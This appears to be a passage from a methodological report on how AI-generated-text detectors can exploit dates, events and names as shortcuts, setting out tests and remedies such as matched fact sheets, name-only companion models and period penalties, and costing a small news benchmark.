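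The verified date must belong to the text itself. When Desai and colleagues measured false positives, they excluded some web pages from before 2022 because the copies had AI-written summaries attached, which were newer than the original pages.

A date in a text is much weaker evidence, because the author can invent it. Accurate details of a recent event are harder to invent, but a model with a search tool can supply them. Both become even less useful once people know a detector relies on them.

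An investigator may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a document's date multiplies the odds of a human author by four, and its writing style multiplies them by three. If the two are independent and the prior odds are even, the combined odds are 12:1, a probability of 92 percent. A detector that uses both would already give those odds. But an investigator who thinks the detector uses only style might multiply by four again to account for the date, giving 48:1, or 98 percent.

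It is therefore better for the detector to judge only the writing and for the investigator to consider the date separately. A detector that uses dates could still be reasonable in a narrow setting where the writers, generators and subjects stay the same, provided its developers report how much of its accuracy comes from the dates. That accuracy would not measure how well it recognises machine writing in general.

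### A cue-only baseline

The first test is whether temporal markers alone can predict the labels in a collection. Researchers keep only each text's years, named events, officeholders and other temporal markers, and train a simple classifier on them. In the first collection in the table above, a rule that labels a text human if it mentions an event from 2026, and machine-written otherwise, would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the detector.

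Blind baselines for membership inference use the same idea. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) applies it to a popular fake-news collection, in which the real articles came from Reuters and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews", had a perfect F1 score because the real and fake articles shared no subject labels.

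A strong baseline shows that the shortcut is available, but a particular detector may not use it. Researchers can test this by running the detector on only the texts that the baseline gets wrong. If the detector's accuracy drops sharply on these texts, it probably relies on the same cue, though the texts may also be difficult for other reasons.

A baseline score near chance doesn't fully rule out the shortcut, because a detector built on a large language model may recognise events that a simple classifier can't date. Researchers can therefore add a second baseline in which a language model estimates when each text was written and a classifier predicts the label from that estimate alone.

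### Replacing years, then events

Changing a text and running the detector again shows whether its verdict depends on the detail that changed. Replacing all years with 2026 barely affected the strongest models tested by Desai and colleagues, but a fuller test would compare several versions of each text:

| Version | What a change in the verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same text again | The detector gives inconsistent answers |
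| All years moved by the same interval | It uses stated years |
| An undatable name replaced, such as that of a bakery | It reacts to editing in general |
| A recent event replaced by a similar older one, with matching names and years | It uses events as well as years |

Shifting every year by the same interval avoids the contradictions that replacing them all with one year can create. A person should replace the events, because a language model might also alter the style. Each replacement should be as specific as the original, such as one named storm for another. Otherwise, the loss of detail may affect the detector's output.

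Researchers should report the detector's scores as well as its verdicts, and count the changes in each direction separately, because an average could hide both. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, adding misleading cues made some detectors systematically wrong but occasionally improved their accuracy.

If replacing a temporal detail changes verdicts more often than rerunning the same text does, and more often than replacing an undatable name does, the detector uses that detail. Otherwise, the detector may still use details that weren't replaced. Sample size also limits what the test can rule out. If none of 190 verdicts changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

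### Splitting the texts by period

A random split puts the same shortcut in the training and test data, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out for fake-news and sarcasm detection. Training on one period and testing on another can stop the shortcut from working, but only if the relationship between date and authorship differs between the two periods.

Verma's fake-news classifier performed almost as well when the test articles came from a different period. It did worse when they covered different subjects, and its ROC-AUC was close to chance on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements. This is most likely because it had learned Reuters' house style, which stayed the same across periods. A classifier can therefore pass a simple period split and still rely on other shortcuts.

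A better test combines human texts from two periods with machine texts about both. Suppose a detector learned from human texts of 2026 and machine texts about 2021. As before, it treats events from 2026 as proof of a human author, 80 percent of the texts about 2026 mention one, and it is right 70 percent of the time on everything else. Its accuracy would be:

| | Machine texts about 2021 | Machine texts about 2026 |
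|---|---|---|
| Human texts from 2021 | 70% | 42% |
| Human texts from 2026 | 82% | 54% |

A detector that used only the writing would score 70 percent in all four cells. Causes other than date could explain a single fall in accuracy much more easily than they could explain this pattern of gains and losses.

The same generator should write all the machine texts, since the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro show how much a change of generator can matter by itself. The prompt should supply facts about 2026 where necessary, but a model given a news report may copy some of its human wording, which could make the text harder to detect for reasons unrelated to its date.

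The proportion of each class must also stay the same. When Verma tested a classifier on new subjects, its F1 score fell from 99.1 to 80.7, mostly because the proportion of fake articles had changed. With the original proportion restored, the score was 94.3.

### Scores with and without datable texts

Researchers can also divide an existing test set into texts with and without temporal markers, and report accuracy and false-positive rates for each group. This takes very little work and shows directly how the detector performs for people who write about timeless subjects. In the opening example, accuracy would be 100 percent on one group and 70 percent on the other.

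The markers may not have caused the gap. Texts without markers may be shorter or belong to different genres, and short texts are harder to classify. In the COLING test by Pudasaini and colleagues, the human texts that the random forest wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it cleared. Researchers should therefore compare texts of similar length and genre.

If the gap remains after this matching, the detector may be using markers, or the writing in datable texts may be easier to recognise. Substitution can help decide which. If there is no gap, then in this collection the detector at least does not measurably disadvantage people who write about timeless subjects.

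### The same tests after anonymisation

Finally, researchers can anonymise the human and machine texts with the same software and repeat the tests. They should give the cue-only baseline any cues that remain, including the number and type of placeholders. If the baseline still predicts the labels, anonymisation has not removed all the cues. To find out whether a detector can learn the remaining cues, researchers need to retrain it on the anonymised texts as well as test the detector trained on the original texts.

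If anonymisation lowers a detector's accuracy, the cause may be the loss of the shortcut, damage to the writing, or both. It can help to repeat the test on a second collection, in which human and machine texts have matching dates and similar amounts of detail. Suppose accuracy falls from 82 to 71 percent on the original collection and from 70 to 68 percent on the matched one. Damage to the writing then probably accounts for about two of the 11 points lost on the original collection, and the loss of the shortcut for the other nine.

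If accuracy barely falls after a cue is removed, the detector may have been relying on the writing itself, or it may have switched to another cue. Verma removed the subject labels, every mention of Reuters and thousands of duplicate articles from the fake-news collection, and the F1 score fell only from 99.4 to 98.1. Even deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words left it at 92.6. A more powerful classifier, a fine-tuned DistilBERT, scored 99.9 on the cleaned collection but only 68.9 on new subjects, with the proportion of fake articles held constant.

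## Other ways to break the link between date and authorship

Besides anonymising texts they have already collected, researchers can collect texts whose dates are unrelated to authorship, or train a detector to rely less on dates and names.

### Giving the generator the same facts

The most direct remedy is to pair each human text with a machine text about the same event, with the same date and facts, as PAN tried to do with its summaries of 2021 news. If both texts name the same storm, mayor and repair bill, a detector can't use those details to tell them apart.

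Pairing texts by subject alone does less to break the link between date and authorship. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of several kinds of detector, uses about 23,000 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers and another 15,000 pairs with answers by the open model Mistral-7B. It also matches the answers' lengths so that detectors can't use length as a shortcut. Even in matched pairs, though, a person may mention a price or a news story that the model leaves out.

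*Synthetic Sources* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 new machine texts. The texts were not paired, and the researchers checked that the machine texts were unrelated to the human ones. Both detectors labelled all 400 correctly. But the two groups could differ in date and subject as well as authorship, so we can't tell from this result which of these differences the detectors used.

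Matching facts takes work because someone has to extract them from each human text without losing details or copying the human wording. The resulting machine texts may also differ from those a detector is used on in practice, since many people give a model only a title or a question.

### Pangram's matched training texts

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a form of pairing used to train a commercial detector. Emi and Spero based each machine text on a human one, with a "mirror prompt", so that the classifier would not learn which topics a language model tends to choose or how long its texts usually are. For a review, the prompt gave the star rating, the business name and the approximate length. For an essay, a model first suggested a title for the human essay and then wrote a new essay with that title. Other prompts included the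 opening sentences of the human text.

These prompts match topic and length, but not every detail that could date a text. A real review might mention a price from 2019, which the mirror would contain only by chance. All the human texts were from 2021 or earlier, while the generators included GPT-4, so the machine texts could also contain later information.

Emi and Spero then trained the detector on about 40,000 examples of each kind of writing, ran it on a much larger pool of human texts, and selected up to 10,000 false positives of each kind. They generated a mirror for each false positive, added both versions to the training data and trained the detector again. The false-positive rate on human texts they had set aside fell from 2.29 to 0.02 percent. Because every added text had a mirror, this procedure was less likely than Dutta and colleagues' to teach the detector to treat old details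 as a sign of a human author. However, the texts set aside were also from 2021 or earlier, so the improvement may not carry over to recent writing.

Pangram Labs continued to use mirrors. In December 2025, it described a training set of 60,000 texts for Pangram 3, for which models edited human texts in response to 303 prompts and also wrote a full mirror of each one. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the newer version's ability to recognise light editing and mixed authorship. It reports that Pangram 4 wrongly flags 0.0041 percent of human texts, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34 percent of machine texts.

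Even with an average this low, the error rate on recent news could be much higher. Suppose recent news made up 1 percent of the human test texts and the detector wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of it. That would add only 0.003 percentage points to the overall rate, even though 0.3 percent is more than 70 times the average.

### Using texts from the same period

Basing both classes on events of 2021, as PAN did, makes authorship fairly certain. But a current generator may add hindsight, and the collection doesn't test how well a detector handles current news. A generator from 2021 would have no hindsight, but its style would differ from current models'.

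Choosing recent texts for both classes solves these problems but creates a worse one, because researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote a recent text. Desai and colleagues therefore relied on Pangram's classifications for their recent news articles.

Using a second detector doesn't settle which articles are AI-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as human and 500 it had classified as AI. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the "human" articles but only 392 of the "AI" ones. The study does not establish which detector was right about the 118 articles they labelled differently.

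Removing every article that a detector flags also spoils the test of that detector. Suppose 900 of 1,000 articles are human-written, and the detector flags nine of these and 90 of the 100 machine-written articles. If researchers discard all 99, the remaining 901 include ten machine-written articles labelled "human". The detector appears to have a false-positive rate of zero, because the researchers have removed the nine human-written articles it wrongly flagged.

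Independent evidence of authorship is better. Researchers can ask writers for drafts and editing histories, although a person could retype a model's text. They can also pay people to write under supervision, which provides the strongest evidence but is expensive, so such collections will be small.

### Renewing the test set

A newer generator may have information about events that the previous one lacked, so a collection balanced for one model can be unbalanced for the next. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* argues that benchmarks should be "recipes, not datasets". Researchers would publish the procedure for building the test and repeat it with new texts and models.

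Renewing the test also makes it harder for developers to train a detector on it. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), which describes one version of the Pangram detector, cautions against treating a public benchmark as a current measure because developers may have trained their detectors on it.

The main drawbacks are that every round needs new human texts and that scores are hard to compare between rounds. If a detector's accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent, the cause could be the new generator, the new events or a change in the detector. Masrour and colleagues released Pangram 3.3 on 13 May 2026, changed how it divides long documents two days later, and fixed a bug on 18 May. They expected the fix to change less than 3 percent of predictions, but that could be enough to affect a close comparison. Researchers should therefore record the exact version of the detector and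 run new versions on some of the old texts.

### Training on copies with different names and dates

When researchers can't rebuild a collection, they can add altered copies of its texts to the training data. Suppose 80 percent of the human texts and none of the machine texts mention a named event from 2026. Researchers copy every text, keep its label, and swap the events between the classes, so that the human copies mention older events and 80 percent of the machine copies mention events from 2026. Across the originals and copies, 40 percent of each class then mentions an event from 2026, so the mention no longer helps to predict the label.

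The exchange covers only the details that researchers find and replace, so events described without a name remain. Swaps can also produce contradictions, such as a prime minister opening a summit held after they left office. If these errors are more common in one class, a detector can learn them as a new cue.

### Replacing people with their offices

Two studies of fake news measured related methods. Their classifiers had to decide whether a news item was real or fake, regardless of whether a person or a machine had written it. They faced a problem similar to the one in machine-text detection, because names that were common in fake news in one period could be common in real news in another.

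Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) call this "diachronic bias" in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*. In their collection of COVID-19 posts from 2020, 98 percent of the occurrences of "donald trump" were in fake items. A classifier trained on these posts could learn to label any item that mentions him as fake.

The researchers replaced each person's name with an office the person had held or, if there was none, an occupation. They took these from copies of Wikidata, a public database, dating from around the time of each collection. "Barack Obama" in a 2015 headline and "Donald Trump" in a 2020 post could both become "President of the United States". They compared this with two other methods, deleting all names (including those of places and organisations) and replacing all names with placeholders. For each method, they fine-tuned BERT on the altered texts. The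 table shows some of the results, as percentages of items BERT classified correctly.

| Training texts | Test texts | Original names | All names deleted | Placeholders | Offices or occupations for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 2007–2015 | Same collection | 68.1 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Headlines, 2007–2015 | COVID-19 posts, 2020 | 53.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Celebrity news, 2016–2017 | COVID-19 posts, 2020 | 58.3 | 76.3 | 56.8 | 72.4 |
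| Headlines, 2007–2015 | Celebrity news, 2016–2017 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| Headlines, 2012–2015 | Headlines, 2016–2018 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 66.4 |

The improvement from 53.0 to 68.9 percent looks large, given that always answering "real" would be right for about 52 percent of the COVID-19 posts. Ordinary placeholders did almost as well, so most of the gain came from removing names rather than adding offices. The two collections also differ in subject and format, so date may explain only part of the gain.

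The last row is better evidence about time, because both groups of headlines come from the same collection. Replacing people with their offices raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Also deleting the other names raised it by 3.2 points, to 67.1 percent. These gains are modest, and the results for celebrity news show that removing names can also lower accuracy.

The method depends on choosing the right office. In one example about COVID-19, the program replaced the name of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, with the label for Chief Minister of Gujarat, a post he had left in 2014. In a collection for machine-text detection, recently created offices could also reveal the period.

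### Separating names from the rest of the text

In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) left the names in the text and changed the training instead. In their data from Weibo, a Chinese social network, 97 percent of the 29 items from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump were real, compared with 33 percent of the 144 from 2018.

They trained two models together. One received only the names in an item, while the other, the main detector, received the whole text. During training, they combined the two models' scores:

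probability of fake = σ(0.8 × text score + 0.2 × name score)

The function σ converts a score into a probability, and a score of zero becomes 50 percent. The researchers also trained the name model to predict the label by itself. After training, they discarded the name model and used only the main detector's score.

This can help because training corrects a model less when the error is smaller. Suppose a real item mentions Trump. The name model gives it a score of −5, strongly favouring "real", and the main detector gives it 0, favouring neither label. The combined score is −1, a 27 percent probability of fake, compared with 50 percent without the name model. Because the error is smaller, training does less to make the main detector associate Trump's name with "real".

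Zhu and colleagues applied the method to five existing fake-news detectors, which they trained on items from before 2018 and tested on items from 2018. The average of the F1 scores for real and fake news rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 on GossipCop, a collection of English celebrity news. The researchers think the gains were smaller on GossipCop because its items are about five times as long and contain more information besides names. They also randomly deleted and masked words and names during training, and their comparison doesn't show how much that contributed to the gains.

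In a further test on ten months of data from a working fake-news system in 2021, the average F1 score improved for all five detectors, by 0.6 to 2.6 percent of its previous value. Accuracy improved for four and fell slightly for one.

The same approach could pair a machine-text detector with a companion model that receives only names, dates and other temporal markers. The companion model would learn some of the link between date and authorship during training, so the main detector would rely on it less. But the main detector would still receive the full text, so it could learn the link from an event missing from the list of markers. The method could also reduce the detector's use of real evidence of machine writing, such as a few invented names that a generator often repeats, because the companion model would learn those too.

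### Penalising features that predict the period

Another method needs no list of names. A second classifier tries to predict a text's period from the detector's internal representation of it, and training penalises the detector when this succeeds. In simplified form, the detector learns to minimise

label error − λ × period error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second classifier meanwhile tries to make its period error as small as possible. In principle, this can remove cues in vocabulary and verb tense that anonymisation would leave in place.

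EANN, one of the five detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested, works this way. They defined its periods by publication year. On Weibo, adding the name model raised EANN's average F1 score from 71.6 to 73.7, which suggests that the penalty had not removed all the unhelpful effects of names. On GossipCop, the score barely changed. The researchers did not test EANN without its penalty, so the results don't show how much the penalty itself helped.

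The method fails if period and authorship coincide. Suppose every human text is from 2026 and every machine text is about 2024. Anything that identifies the author then also predicts the period, so a strong penalty would remove the evidence of machine writing along with the dates. Researchers need to either collect human and machine texts from each period or apply the penalty only to human texts from several periods. The second option would discourage the detector from using differences between old and new human writing without penalising it for recognising machine text.

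### How these remedies compare with anonymisation

| Remedy | Cues it removes | What it does to the text | What the builder must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation | Names and dates that the software finds | Adds placeholders or changes the wording | Which kinds of detail to hide |
| Same facts for both classes | Differences in the supplied facts, including unnamed events | Leaves the human text intact but limits what the machine text covers | The facts behind each human text |
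| Same period for both classes | Differences in date, but not in the amount of detail | Nothing | When each text was written and who wrote it |
| Renewed test set | None directly, but old cues may stop working | Replaces old texts with new ones | The generator's cutoff and who wrote the new texts |
| Swapped names and dates | Only the details exchanged | Can make copies false or contradictory | Which details are datable and what could replace them |
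| Separate name model | Part of the effect of listed names | Nothing | Which words are names |
| Period penalty | Potentially any feature that predicts the period | Nothing | The period of every text in the penalty |

Anonymisation requires the least knowledge about a collection, since researchers can use it without knowing when each text was written, but it leaves the most cues in place. Giving the model the same facts as the human writers deals with many of these cues without damaging the human writing, though this works only for texts that researchers can still generate.

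The last three methods in the table change the detector, so someone testing a commercial product can't use them. That person can still build a balanced test set, which would expose a shortcut but not remove it from the product.

### A small news benchmark

Suppose a team wants to test detectors on news reports and has a generator with a training cutoff in January 2026. The team could build the benchmark as follows:

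1. Choose 100 events from 2021 and 100 from October 2026, with the same mix of politics, business, sport and local news in each group.
2. Write a fact sheet for each event from public records, not from news articles, so that neither the reporters nor the generator can copy a journalist's wording. Each sheet contains 12 facts, two quotations and a publication date.
3. Pay 20 reporters to write ten reports each, five about each year. They work under supervision, without AI tools or internet access.
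4. Give the generator the same sheets and instructions, without a search tool. Each report should have about 300 words, include all 12 facts and add no others.
5. Count the names, dates and figures in a small trial batch. If one class contains more, revise the instructions before producing the rest.

For the bridge report, the sheet would include Elena Varga's name, the £38 million repair, the £4 toll and the city's AI assistant. Both versions would then contain the clues that anonymisation might miss.

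| | Events from 2021 | Events from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 100 | 100 |
| Machine reports | 100 | 100 |

A detector that labelled every report mentioning a 2026 event as human-written would be correct on 200 of these 400 reports, the same as guessing. The team could then use the tests from the previous section to look for cues that the design did not control for.

If reporters write about 2021 now, instead of the team using articles from that year, all the human reports will use current vocabulary and their authorship will be equally certain. But reports written from fact sheets are probably more uniform than ordinary journalism, so the team could also run the detectors on 100 published articles from 2021. If a detector flagged the commissioned reports much more often, the artificial set-up might be the cause.

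The instructions should not ask the generator to copy a particular reporter's style, because that would test something else. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures such imitations separately from texts generated from a basic prompt.

Anyone who later used the collection for training would have to keep both reports about an event together, in either the training data or the test data. Ozaman similarly separated the topics in AINA-KK between training and testing, and also used different prompt templates for each.

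The human reports would account for most of the cost, at $30,000 assuming a fee of $150 each. Running all 400 reports through Pangram 4 would cost about $60, at the price of $0.05 per 100 words given by The Decoder, a technology news site.

This benchmark could reveal a large difference between the two years, but it could not confirm a very low false-positive rate. Even if a detector flagged none of the 200 human reports, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The uncertainty is greater because only 20 reporters wrote them, and reports by the same person tend to resemble each other.

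When a new generator appears, it can write its own versions from the existing 200 sheets. The team would also commission 40 reports on events after the new model's cutoff, for $6,000, and keep the old reports for comparison. If a detector also did worse on the new generator's versions of the old events, the new events could not be the only cause.
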